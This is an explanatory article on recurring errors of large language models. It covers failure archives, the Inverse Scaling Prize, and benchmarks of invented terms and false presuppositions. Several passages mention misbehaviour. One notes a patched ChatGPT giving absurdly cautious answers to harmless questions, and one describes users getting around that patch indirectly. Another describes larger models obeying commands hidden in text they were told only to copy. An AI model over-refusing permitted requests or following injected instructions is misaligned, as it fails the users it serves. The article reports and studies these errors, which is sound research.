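# Recurring errors of large language models: the main categories and how they are found

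## What makes an error systematic

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to answer questions, write software and prove theorems. Some of their mistakes are scattered slips, while others recur in the same form. For example, a model might describe a festival that never took place, answer a question as if it were a famous one it resembles, miscount the items in a list, or choose one answer to a paradox that has no correct answer. Researchers collect these errors, test for them, try to explain them and sort them into named categories.

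A model's general ability is a poor guide to where it will make systematic errors. Heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the main international review of AI safety, reports the review's finding that general-purpose models can excel in complex settings and still fail at tasks as simple as counting objects.

### How a language model produces text

Models read and write in tokens, units that are often a word or a piece of one. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, gives "apple" as a single token and splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able". A program called a tokenizer splits the text using a vocabulary fixed before the model's training begins. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) mentions a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. A model therefore receives "believ" as one entry in its vocabulary rather than as six letters,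 which matters when a user asks it to count letters.

Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These are numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, as *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Software picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until a special token marks the end. In the first stage of training, pre-training, developers feed the model an enormous collection of documents and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a text with tokens x₁ to xₙ, training tries to make this sum small:

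−[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

The formula has no term for truth, so a true continuation gets a high probability only to the extent that the documents make it likely.

Pre-training yields a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Further training turns it into an assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual methods: more training on selected examples, rewards for answers that people prefer, and rewards for verifiably correct answers in mathematics and code. The model still works by predicting tokens, but this training changes the probabilities it assigns to them.

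A reasoning model is further trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) dates these models to 2024 and after, with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as early examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that wrote no intermediate steps answered "sugar cube" and then gave a reason why each line fitted. A reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues before answering "coffee bean".

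*State over Tokens* (2025) treats the steps a model writes before its answer as working storage, text that carries intermediate results from one round of computation to the next. It cites experiments that contradict the view that these steps describe how the model reached its answer. This limits what anyone can learn about an error by reading the output alone, however detailed it is.

### Failure cases and failure modes

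Finding a pattern in errors requires first deciding which answers are errors. Researchers usually do this with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. When the answers are free text, a second language model, called a judge model, often scores them. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) used a judge model to score answers to questions about more than 60,000 invented terms and names. The judge model classified each response as either abstaining, meaning that the tested model declined to answer or said that no such thing exists, or supplying information about the thing anyway.

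Scoring can itself create a pattern of apparent errors. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *PROBELLM* that ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers are easily mistaken for model failures. A judge that consistently misreads one type of answer would also produce a convincing category of error that the model doesn't make. For this reason, researchers often have people regrade a sample of the answers.

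Huang and colleagues define a failure case as one input on which a model gives a wrong output, and a failure mode, or error category, as a set of failure cases that go wrong in the same way. A systematic error is one that recurs more often than usual on a kind of input that someone can describe. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) formalizes this idea. A slice is a describable group of inputs, and it counts as an error slice if its average error exceeds the average error over all inputs by more than a margin ε, which the investigator sets.

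Error rates can differ greatly between types of input. *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026) tested two systems that inflect Japanese verbs. They got one irregular type wrong 43% and 60% of the time, more than 70 times the rate for an ordinary type. Wrong answers that lean in one direction are also a sign of a pattern, even without a comparison of error rates. *VakyArth* (2026), a test of whether models grasp what speakers of Indian languages mean beyond their literal words, included wrong options that took the words literally. When models chose a wrong option, they chose the literal one 59.1% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance.

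The distinction between systematic and random errors matters partly because it determines what a developer can do about them. In *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development*, Patterson, South and colleagues (2026) discuss software that extracts facts from medical records. They write that systematic errors in this software have a common cause, so one repair removes many of them, while random errors have no single cause and limit the accuracy achievable in practice. They put hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or invented, in a third class, reasoning that the model generates them independently of the source text.

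That last step goes too far, at least for language models in general. Jung and Gonen found that six models failed to abstain 16.2% of the time when asked whether an invented thing existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. An error whose rate doubles when the question is worded differently is systematic in the sense defined above, whatever its cause.

It is harder to decide whether two errors go wrong in the same way. Grouping failures by topic, such as chemistry or counting, is easy but can combine several failure modes. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) tested several models on identical counting questions. When OLMo and Llama models were wrong, their answers were too low in 95 to 99% of cases. A Qwen model's wrong answers were too low only 46% of the time, and its performance depended heavily on whether the list had an even or odd number of items. A fix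 for undercounting would therefore do little for the Qwen model.

Models can also fail in the same way on different topics, as when one invents a court case and another invents a chemical process. Huang and colleagues therefore group failures using a description of each error along with the question, so that the groups reflect how the model fails as well as what the question was about. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) sets a stricter standard, that the predictions in a group should be wrong for the same reasons. However, those reasons are not visible in an answer, and most categories in use are based on what the errors look like.

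### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 90 wrong, an error rate of 9%. Fifty of the questions ask for a count, and the model gets 30 of those wrong, or 60%. It gets 60 of the other 950 wrong, or 6.3%.

| Questions | Number | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a count | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All others | 950 | 60 | 6.3% |
| Total | 1,000 | 90 | 9% |

If the 90 errors had fallen on the questions at random, the counting group would have had about 50 × 0.09 = 4.5 errors. The standard deviation is about 2, so anything from 1 to 8 would be unremarkable. Thirty errors is almost 13 standard deviations above the expected number, and the probability of getting 30 or more by chance is about 4 in 10²¹.

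Gaps of this size occur in real audits. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) asked a model 160 questions that required it to find a project's code in a set of linked tables. The model got 65% wrong when finding the code took three lookups, and 7.5% wrong when it took one.

The calculation assumes that somebody chose the counting group before looking at the errors. In practice, people usually read through the failures first, notice that many involve counting, and then compute the rate. This changes the arithmetic, because they would have noticed any other pattern just as readily. A group of 50 questions picked at random from the same 1,000 has about a 3% chance of containing nine or more errors, which is at least twice the overall rate. Among 100 such groups, the chance that at least one has that many errors is about 95%.

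*Current misconception 3* recounts a well-known example from medicine. Investigators in a trial of aspirin, with over 17,000 heart attack patients, split the results by astrological birth sign. Overall, 804 patients died within a month on aspirin and 1,016 on placebo. Splitting the patients into twelve groups was enough to make the drug seem useless for those born under Libra or Gemini, with 150 deaths on aspirin and 147 on placebo, and to make it seem to halve mortality among Capricorns.

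A result of 30 out of 50 would still be evidence of a systematic error after a search through millions of groups fixed in advance, but not if the group could be defined without any limits. Someone who defines the group after reading the errors can keep adjusting the description (counts of letters, but not of words; lists, but only long ones) until it fits them. At the extreme, a group made up of exactly the 90 wrong answers has an error rate of 100% but is useless for predicting other errors. The remedy is to write the description down, then measure the error rate on new questions, some that match it and some that do not.

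Many plausible descriptions fail this check. In a study by Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, people looked at groups of photographs that included many an image-recognition model had got wrong, then described where the model was weak. Only 70 of the 136 descriptions (51%) were correct, meaning that the model's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points worse on new photographs that matched them. For the groups that automated tools had assembled, a description that fitted more of the photographs was no more likely to be correct. This is older work on images, but the problem is not specific to images.

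Repantis and colleagues turned the check into a procedure. They first list properties of the questions, such as length or the number of lookups. They then shuffle each property's yes-or-no labels among the questions, which keeps the number of marked questions the same but removes any connection with the errors, and measure how large a gap in error rate arises by chance. The gap for a real property must exceed a threshold based on these chance gaps. The property must then show a gap of at least ten points, in the same direction, on questions that played no part in the selection.

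Passing such a check is good evidence that a pattern is real, but a real pattern can also fail it when the sample is small. With 160 questions, the true gap would have to be 36 or 37 points for the procedure to find a single real pattern about 80% of the time. It would usually miss a gap of 15 points.

Confirming a gap does not establish its cause. If the 50 counting questions are also the longest, their length could be causing the failures. The 30 failures might also belong to several failure modes, as the list-counting results suggest.

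### Four categories

Four categories of error recur throughout the research.

A false presupposition is something untrue that a question takes for granted. Jung and Gonen invented terms such as "entermolecule chemistry". A user who asks when that term originated assumes that it exists, and a model that replies with a date accepts the assumption.

Popularity bias means that models are more accurate on well-known facts and that they drift towards a well-known answer when another is correct. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) uses the riddle of a cowboy who rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is simply three days after Friday. A model with this bias still explains this with the horse. Across 30 such pairs, nine models with extended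 reasoning switched off averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of error on altered logic puzzles.

Counting errors are what the name suggests: a model receives a list of eleven words and says that there are ten.

Models make errors when they treat paradoxes as ordinary questions. For example, a model might be asked about a barber who lives in a village and shaves all the villagers who do not shave themselves, and nobody else. If the question is whether the barber shaves himself, a model that answers "yes" is wrong, because either answer leads to a contradiction and so no such barber can exist.

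These four categories overlap, and they are not all of the same type. "Counting" and "paradoxes" name kinds of question, while a pull towards the famous answer is a way of going wrong. The barber paradox also fits under false presuppositions, since the question assumes a man who cannot exist. A taxonomy is a list of named failure modes with rules for assigning cases to them. Those rules have to cover such overlaps, and different authors handle them differently.

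Some evidence for the categories comes from archives of striking failures that people save by hand. Controlled tests change one feature of a question and keep the rest the same. Theorists predict errors from how developers train models, and other researchers look for the source of an error in the model's internal computation. People or programs sort large numbers of failures into groups; Huang and colleagues' software, for example, searches for new failures and clusters them. Records of systems in use show which errors ordinary users encounter. Researchers can also have two people sort the same failures, or sort them under two taxonomies, and check whether each failure ends up in the same category.

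## Archives and contests: failures collected by hand

The simplest way to study recurring errors is to save examples of them. An archive of wrong answers can suggest categories, but nobody can calculate an error rate from it unless its makers also kept the questions the model got right.

### Question sets and archives

In *General-Purpose Question-Answering with Macaw*, Tafjord and Clark (2021) tried to break Macaw, their question-answering model, with a wide variety of questions. They recorded all 300 questions they tried, including the ones Macaw answered correctly, and named the collection Challenge300. They then put the same questions to three other models and graded the answers by hand. Macaw scored 75% and OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 scored 65%.

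They sorted the questions loosely into 22 categories, choosing the dominant one when a question fitted several. Among categories with at least five questions, the four models did best on general knowledge, averaging 81%, and worst on false presuppositions, averaging 3%. For example, Macaw answered that Mark Zuckerberg was 17 when he founded Google. Macaw got one of the nine false-presupposition questions right, replying "no year" when asked what year Tom Hanks landed on the moon, and the other three models got all nine wrong.

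Nine questions is a small sample. A model that answers a quarter of all such questions correctly would still miss all nine about 7.5% of the time. Most of the other categories are similarly small or smaller. Ten of the 22 contain fewer than five questions, and mathematics contains two.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 produced far more material, because more than a million people tried it within days and many posted its mistakes online. In January 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who had been publicizing the limits of language models for years, opened a public tracker to gather these reports. They set out its rules in *Large Language Models like ChatGPT say The Darnedest Things*. Contributors had to name the model, describe the error briefly, include a screenshot or the text, and give an email address, which stayed private. They could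 also assign an error type or invent a new one.

In one early entry, ChatGPT miscounted a list of four things it had just written. In another, someone asked whether any two prime numbers differ by exactly 3. ChatGPT gave 2 and 5, the only such pair, but added 3 and 6, 5 and 8, and several more, then offered a proof that there are infinitely many. A third entry concerns seven invented academic references.

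The error types included math, logic, physical reasoning, temporal reasoning, bias and factual error, along with one-off labels such as "Misunderstanding 'same'". Davis applied them inconsistently, filing the list of four under logic and three other counting errors from the same day under math. Marcus and Davis called the taxonomy "rough, arbitrary, and incomplete". They also found some examples less than compelling, but preferred to include too many rather than too few.

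*A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* (Borji, 2023) appeared a month later and was more orderly. Most of its examples came from Twitter. The first version had ten categories and the last, in April 2023, had eleven: reasoning, logic, mathematics and arithmetic, factual errors, bias and discrimination, wit and humor, coding, grammar and spelling, self-awareness, ethics and morality, and a category for everything else. Borji acknowledged that the choice of categories was arbitrary. They also overlap, since a model that invents a programming function has made both a coding error and a factual one.

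A classification published in the journal *AI & Society* in June 2026 sorts failures by their supposed origin instead. Harry Collins, Simon Thorne and two colleagues distinguish 13 kinds of problem and illustrate each with an example. Three are failures of reflexivity (roughly, self-examination), four arise from the way models interact with people, and six are simple technical mistakes. The researchers trace the problems mainly to the sources from which models get their information.

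Cardiff Met's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) summarizes the argument. Through upbringing, schooling and life in a community, people learn when evidence is good enough and when to admit uncertainty. Models learn from internet text without any of this, so they have what the four researchers call a "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not they have a reliable basis for doing so.

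That describes what Macaw did with the question about Zuckerberg well, but it is less convincing as a general explanation. A general tendency to answer would not by itself explain why the wording of the question affected how often models abstained in Jung and Gonen's tests. The 13 examples also cannot establish a common cause, because the people who proposed the cause picked the examples.

### What one recorded failure can show

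A recorded failure shows that a particular model gave a particular wrong answer at least once. This is enough to refute the claim that models never make that kind of error, and it can draw attention to errors that specialists have overlooked. Marcus and Davis, for example, had been thinking about tests for such errors for three years, including tests of simple arithmetic, but had not thought to check whether the models could count.

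A single case does not show how often the error happens. Because software usually picks tokens with some randomness, the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Marcus and Davis report that the question "What will be the gender of the first US President?" drew correct answers, incorrect answers and refusals.

The reasons a model gives can vary even when its answer stays the same. One contributor to the tracker gave ChatGPT the same puzzle about choosing an apartment four times. It picked the right apartment every time, so checking only the final answers would have revealed no error. But in one run it wrote that the apartment was on a main street, and in another that it was not.

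When many people try the same question, even a rare error will probably appear. Suppose a model gets a question wrong in 1% of runs and 500 people ask it. The probability that at least one of them sees the error is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. Anyone who sees it has more reason to post a screenshot than the people who get a correct answer.

Sarkar (2025) argues that many people who share ridiculous AI answers, such as the advice to eat one small rock per day, wanted something to talk about rather than a correct answer, and that in this sense the answers are correct. That seems too generous, since the advice is bad whatever the person's motive for asking. But the motive matters when estimating how common such errors are, because people trying to make a model look foolish will choose different questions from people who need help. Sarkar advises researchers not to use these answers as rhetorical devices,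 arguing that this can undermine concern about genuine risks and failures.

It is also hard to tell from one example which feature of the question caused the error. Marcus and Davis cite research in which models did arithmetic more accurately with numbers that are common in their training text, such as 24, than with less common ones, such as 23. So a wrong answer to a sum might reflect a weakness at addition in general or only with uncommon numbers. Finding out which would require testing the model on many sums that differ in one respect at a time.

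Finally, publicizing a failure can lead developers to change the model. In December 2022 Steven Piantadosi posted examples in which ChatGPT associated being a good scientist with being white and male. OpenAI quickly added a patch that answered such requests with a largely canned refusal. The original prompt then produced an emphatic statement that race and gender should not be criteria. But users could still get around the patch by asking indirectly, and ChatGPT also gave absurdly cautious answers to harmless questions. Anyone who retested only the original prompt would have concluded that the problem was solved.

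### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest held in 2022, offered money for tasks on which larger models do worse. Models usually perform better as developers increase their scale, meaning the size of the model, the amount of training text and the computing power used in training. The organizers reasoned that a task that reversed this trend could expose an error that training encourages and that more training of the same kind would not fix.

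*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest's rules. Entrants had to submit at least 300 questions with correct answers, explain why the task mattered and plot the results for GPT-3 models of different sizes. The organizers also ran each task on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, to guard against tasks that only exploited a quirk of GPT-3. They had people answer at least 50 questions from each winning task, because a list of true-or-false questions with the answers swapped would also show inverse scaling. The human answers matched the official ones at least 98% of the time.

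The contest drew 99 submissions, and 11 won third prizes of $5,000. Nobody won a second prize of $20,000 or the grand prize of $100,000. Many tasks had the right trend, but their designers had not shown convincingly that the failure would matter in the real world.

| Task | What the model has to do | Suspected cause |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence exactly, including its mistake | Strong prior |
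| Memo Trap | End a famous phrase with a different word | Strong prior |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | Strong prior |
| Prompt Injection | Copy or capitalize a sentence that contains a command, without obeying it | Strong prior |
| Modus Tollens | Recognize that "if P then Q" and "not Q" imply "not P" | Unwanted imitation |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern when told to | Distractor task |
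| NeQA | Answer a question that contains "not" | Distractor task |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | Distractor task |
| Into the Unknown | Pick the new fact that would help answer a question | Distractor task |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | Misleading examples |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after many examples with the same solution | Misleading examples |

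A strong prior is a tendency to repeat text learned in training instead of following instructions in the prompt. Asked for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", a model with this problem writes "fonder". This error resembles the popularity bias that appears when someone alters a well-known riddle. Unwanted imitation means repeating human mistakes from the training text, and many people get this logical rule wrong.

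In the last group, the prompt includes worked examples that are correct but share an accidental pattern. The examples in Hindsight Neglect all involve good bets that won or bad bets that lost. In the final question, a player takes a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and wins. The bet loses $46.70 on average (0.94 × 50 − 0.06 × 5), so taking it was a mistake. A model that has picked up the pattern in the examples labels the decision correct because the player won.

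A distractor task is an easier task that resembles the real one. The smallest models can do neither, so they guess. Somewhat larger models do the easy task instead of the real one, so they consistently give the wrong answer and their accuracy falls below chance. When asked what a beagle is not a type of, for example, they choose "dog" because they connect the two words and miss the "not". If this explanation is right, still larger models should eventually manage the real task and accuracy should rise again, giving a U-shaped curve.

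In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this with Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and used five times as much computing power as any model in the contest. Only four of the eleven tasks still showed inverse scaling, and Wei and colleagues attributed the recoveries to distractor tasks.

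McKenzie and colleagues agree with the other team about the shape of the curve, but point out that some of these recoveries were incomplete. On Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA, the larger PaLM models did better than the middle-sized ones but still worse than the small ones.

The organizers also obtained some results for GPT-4. It was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra, did well on Into the Unknown and scored 100% on Hindsight Neglect. Its results on Pattern Match Suppression were mixed. It scored below chance on Memo Trap and lower than every GPT-3 model. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results don't show how current models would do.

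The Modus Tollens results are weaker evidence about logic than they look, because the correct answer to every question in that set is "yes". In most series of models, accuracy fell from nearly 100% for the small models to nearly 0% for the large ones, which would also happen if larger models simply tended to answer "no" to questions in this format. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance.

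Trends also reversed from improvement to decline. On Prompt Injection, the smallest models could not do the copying task, and somewhat larger ones learned to do it. Still larger models did worse again, apparently because models that are better at following instructions also follow those hidden in the text. Training models to follow instructions did not reliably help. On Resisting Correction, two series of models with such training showed stronger inverse scaling, although the task is to follow a simple instruction.

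*Emergent inabilities?* (2023) tests models at successive stages of pre-training on the ten multiple-choice winners. It warns that a model that does well on a test at a small scale may suddenly do worse as the scale increases. Good results on an archive of old failures therefore don't guarantee that the next model will also do well on them.

### Whether larger models stop making these errors

In his 2022 essay *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that most such errors go away as models grow. He described a cycle in which a critic, usually Marcus, shows that a new model fails at trivial tasks and concludes that the tasks require true intelligence. A year or two later, a bigger model of the same general design does them easily, and the critic finds other tasks.

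Alexander tested this on prompts that Marcus had published. He gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and by his count it got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he graded. He scored it 4.5 out of 6 on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. The next year, a reader tried all 15 prompts on GPT-4, which answered every one correctly.

Some of the original failures were largely due to the wording of the prompt. Marcus had given GPT-2 the opening "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" and counted the completion "Spanish" as wrong. The newer GPT-3 also produced "Spanish". But Americans rarely announce that they speak fluent English, so another language is a likely continuation. When Alexander asked for the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, GPT-3 gave "English".

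Fifteen correct answers are encouraging but consistent with a fairly high error rate. A model that failed one run in ten on such prompts would still get all 15 right about 21% of the time. The prompts had also been online for years before GPT-4 was tested, so they could have been in its training data. Alexander had tried to rule this out for GPT-3 by adding a similar question of his own to each prompt. The reader who tested GPT-4 reworded only a couple of the prompts, and GPT-4 did just as well on those.

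Marcus's position is compatible with all these results because it is about kinds of error. Marcus and Davis wrote that ChatGPT made "all the same kinds of mistakes that its predecessors did". They considered this inevitable in a system trained to produce one plausible word after another without engaging with meaning. On this view, little can be learned from success on an old example, because the model may have seen something like it in training or the developer may have fixed that particular error. Success on new, unpublished questions would count against Marcus if they required the same abilities as the old ones but did not otherwise resemble them.

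This standard is reasonable, but "the same kind" must be defined before anyone looks for new failures. The tracker's "physical reasoning" category covers frying an egg, explaining an eclipse and pouring water from a tall glass into a wide pot. A critic can almost always find another failure that fits a category that broad, so the category will seem permanent even if models improve at everything in it. Alexander conceded that his retests did not prove Marcus wrong. A chatbot can stop making a specific silly mistake and still lack the ability that the mistake suggested was missing.

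The prize tasks come closer to a fair test, because their designers chose the type of question before anyone tested PaLM or GPT-4 on it. The results support Alexander on several tasks and Marcus on Memo Trap.

More recent evidence of inverse scaling is harder to interpret. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems on which models with up to 10 billion parameters outperformed models with at least 70 billion by an average of 28.4 percentage points. The paper takes it as a sign of a systematic effect that all 115 gaps favor the small models. But the researchers selected those problems because the small models did better on them, so every gap had to favor the small models. To show that the effect is systematic, the gap would have to appear again on fresh runs or in models that played no part in the selection.

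New variants of old questions, such as the altered riddles in *The Riddle Riddle*, provide some support for Marcus, at least when models answer without extended reasoning. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), Collins and Thorne invented a new prompt based on the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors. They gave it to several models and a panel of people, and the two sets of responses were "starkly different".

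Collins and Thorne nevertheless expect the models' responses to match people's before long. They would not take this as evidence of intelligence, because they think the success would come from what people had written. On their account, Alexander is right that the error will disappear, but its disappearance would not refute Marcus. Someone would have to invent another puzzle to find out whether the underlying weakness had gone too.

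## Controlled tests: questions about things that are false or do not exist

In controlled tests, researchers ask about the same invented thing or false claim in several ways and compare the answers. If a chatbot describes an event that never happened, a screenshot records only that answer, while a controlled test can also show what the model would have answered if the user had simply asked whether the event took place.

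### What a question takes for granted

"Anna regrets selling the car" states that Anna has a regret and presupposes that she sold the car. Linguists test for a presupposition by negating the sentence. "Anna doesn't regret selling the car" denies the regret, but listeners will still conclude that she sold the car. Negation does not preserve an ordinary implication. "Anna sold a red car" implies that she sold a car, but "Anna didn't sell a red car" leaves open whether she sold one.

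Questions have presuppositions too. Anyone who answers "Why does Anna regret selling the car?" with a reason accepts that she sold it. If she still has the car, a good answer has to say that she didn't sell it.

Some questions ask about things that do not exist. "Where did the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival take place?" uses a festival name that Jung and Gonen generated with software. Other questions contain false assumptions about things that do exist. For example, Tafjord and Clark asked Macaw how old Mark Zuckerberg was when he founded Google, a company he did not found.

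False claims about real things should be easier for a model to catch than questions about things that do not exist. A model that has learned who founded Google has a fact that conflicts with a question naming the wrong founder. For an invented festival, the only clue is that the name is unfamiliar, which is also true of many real festivals.

In 2023 and 2024, researchers built several collections of questions with false or questionable assumptions. For CREPE, Yu and colleagues took questions from an online forum and found false presuppositions in 25% of them. Kim and colleagues based (QA)² on search-engine queries with questionable assumptions, and Hu and colleagues assembled FalseQA from questions that people wrote with false premises. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) cites this work as evidence that even models trained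 for the task could not reliably spot and refute false presuppositions. For UPHILL, Kaur and colleagues varied how strongly a question expressed a health claim. Models agreed more often when the wording was stronger, even if the claim was false.

### Inventing things that do not exist

To test existence presuppositions (assumptions that a named thing exists) on a large scale, Jung and Gonen needed thousands of names that sound real but refer to nothing. They started from 17 sources of real medical, scientific and legal terms and names of events, places and creative works.

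To invent terms, their software split words near common prefixes and suffixes and joined the pieces, turning "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule". It then replaced half the words in a real term with these made-up words, so "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". To invent names, it attached a less frequent word or phrase to a frequent pattern from the same category, producing "Battle for Wagner" and "Methods in Intelligent Human".

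This gave 109,573 candidates. Jung and Gonen searched Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents, for each one in four capitalization styles. They discarded the 31,001 (28%) that appeared at least once. They also limited how often any one pattern could recur among the names, which left 36,901 terms and 25,510 names, or 62,411 in all.

Something can exist without appearing in Dolma, whose data ends in 2023, and a search for exact matches misses small variations in wording. To estimate how many of the supposedly nonexistent things were real, Jung and Gonen had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash look up 2,260 of the terms and names with Google Search. It flagged 104 (4.6%) as existing. In a separate check, 156 (6.9%) appeared in Dolma in a slightly different form. Removing either group changed no result by more than 1.7 percentage points.

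A harder problem is that some of the invented terms have an obvious meaning. Levamisole is a drug, so a reader could reasonably take "levamisole dermatitis" to mean skin inflammation caused by the drug. A model that gives this definition without a caveat counts as hallucinating, even though the answer is sensible.

### Asking whether, what, when and where

Jung and Gonen asked several questions about each invented thing. Questions about its meaning, date or place presuppose that it exists, but "Does the term 'X' actually exist?" does not.

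They ran six models, each with between 7 and 12 billion parameters, on the full set. The average error rate more than doubled from existence questions (16.2%) to meaning questions (33.4%), and all six models did worse on meaning. Gemma 3 had by far the highest rates, at 46% and 87%, but the average also more than doubled without it, from 10.2% to 22.8%.

The presupposition does not seem to be the whole explanation. If it were, questions about dates and places should be as difficult as questions about meaning. The six models' average results were 22.0% for dates and 28.7% for places. Llama 3.1 8B failed to abstain on 10% of existence questions but only 1.4% of date questions, the opposite of what one would expect from the presupposition.

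Jung and Gonen suggest that models also invent more when a question has many possible answers, as a request for a definition does and a request for a date does not. In line with this, models invented more when asked about a term's etymology, its uses or its relation to other terms than when asked for a date or place. Terms like "levamisole dermatitis" probably also widen the gap, because a model can work out a meaning from the parts of the term but cannot work out a date.

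Models were also somewhat more likely to invent details about made-up terms and names that more closely resembled the real ones they were based on, but the correlation between similarity and error rate was weak (0.21).

Newer and larger models did not reliably do better. The table shows how often several models failed to abstain, as a percentage of questions about a subset of 1,060 invented terms.

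| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.2 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3.8 | 13.7 | 6.9 | 14.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.9 | 50.9 | 5.9 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8 | 37.0 | 7.0 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 | 14.1 | 27.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, brief reasoning | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest model in the study, rarely accepted that an invented term existed when asked directly, but it gave a meaning for two in five invented terms. For invented names, it failed to abstain on 9.0% of existence questions and 30.8% of meaning questions. It did worse than its predecessor in seven of eight comparisons, which covered four kinds of question for both terms and names.

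Within the Qwen 3 family, error rates generally fell as model size increased to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion. The effect of size is harder to isolate in the Llama comparison because the larger model is also a later version.

Training on a specialist subject had mixed effects. MedGemma, a medical model, failed to abstain on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for a general Gemma model of the same size. SaulLM, a legal model, failed to abstain on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for its general counterpart.

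The evidence on reasoning is hard to interpret. GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, had very high rates on everything except existence questions. When it was set to reason for longer, its rate for places fell from 72.7% to 43.9%, but it finished only a quarter of its answers before reaching the token limit, and Jung and Gonen counted only finished answers. GPT-OSS also differs from the non-reasoning models in its training and design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. However, results from AbstentionBench, another set of unanswerable questions, also suggest that reasoning models do worse.

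### Rare things and web search

Few users ask about invented topics like entermolecule chemistry, but many ask about obscure real ones. Jung and Gonen therefore repeated the questions with real terms and names, some rare (no more than 15 appearances in Dolma) and some common (at least 500).

Across 64 combinations of model, kind of question and kind of thing (term or name), abstention rates for invented things had a correlation of 0.777 with those for rare things but only 0.306 with those for common things. Models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare things, for example by expressing uncertainty or suggesting that the user had made a typo. When they abstained on common things, they more often accepted that the thing existed but did not give the date or place requested.

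The high correlation makes invented names a useful stand-in for obscure ones, though the rates may differ. It also suggests that these models cannot easily distinguish something that doesn't exist from something they know little about. If so, a model is justified in saying that it doesn't know a term, but will sometimes be wrong if it says that the term doesn't exist.

Jung and Gonen noticed that web search helped commercial chatbots abstain on many invented things, probably because it found no matches, but they did not measure the effect. Their check with Google Search allows a rough comparison for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without search, the model failed to abstain on about 7% of existence questions about the 2,260 terms and names. With search, it flagged 4.6% of them as real, and some of those flagged may really exist. The comparison does not cover meaning questions, where the model had much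 more room to improve.

Jung and Gonen doubt that search solves the problem. A search for a rare term may return a few matches but too little information to prevent an invented answer, and search may work less well in languages other than English. Some organizations, especially in health and national security, cannot let a model search the web.

### False claims about real things

Sathyanathan and colleagues tested false presuppositions about real things using roughly 13,000 claims, some true, some false and a few mixed. Of these, 1,945 were health claims from UPHILL, 693 were scientific claims written by experts, and 10,418 came from a game in which people wrote deliberately tricky claims based on Wikipedia.

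For each claim, they used prompts at five levels of presupposition. Suppose the false claim is that vitamin C prevents measles. Prompts at each level might look like this:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| 0: neutral | Does vitamin C prevent measles? |
| 1: mild | I've heard vitamin C might prevent measles. Is that right? |
| 2: unequivocal | Which studies show that vitamin C prevents measles? |
| 3: writing request | Write an article on how vitamin C prevents measles. |
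| 4: writing demand | Write a report proving that vitamin C prevents measles, and cite authoritative sources. |

A judge model classified each response as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it or neutral. A response counted as accurate if it agreed with a true claim, disagreed with a false one or was neutral about a mixed one.

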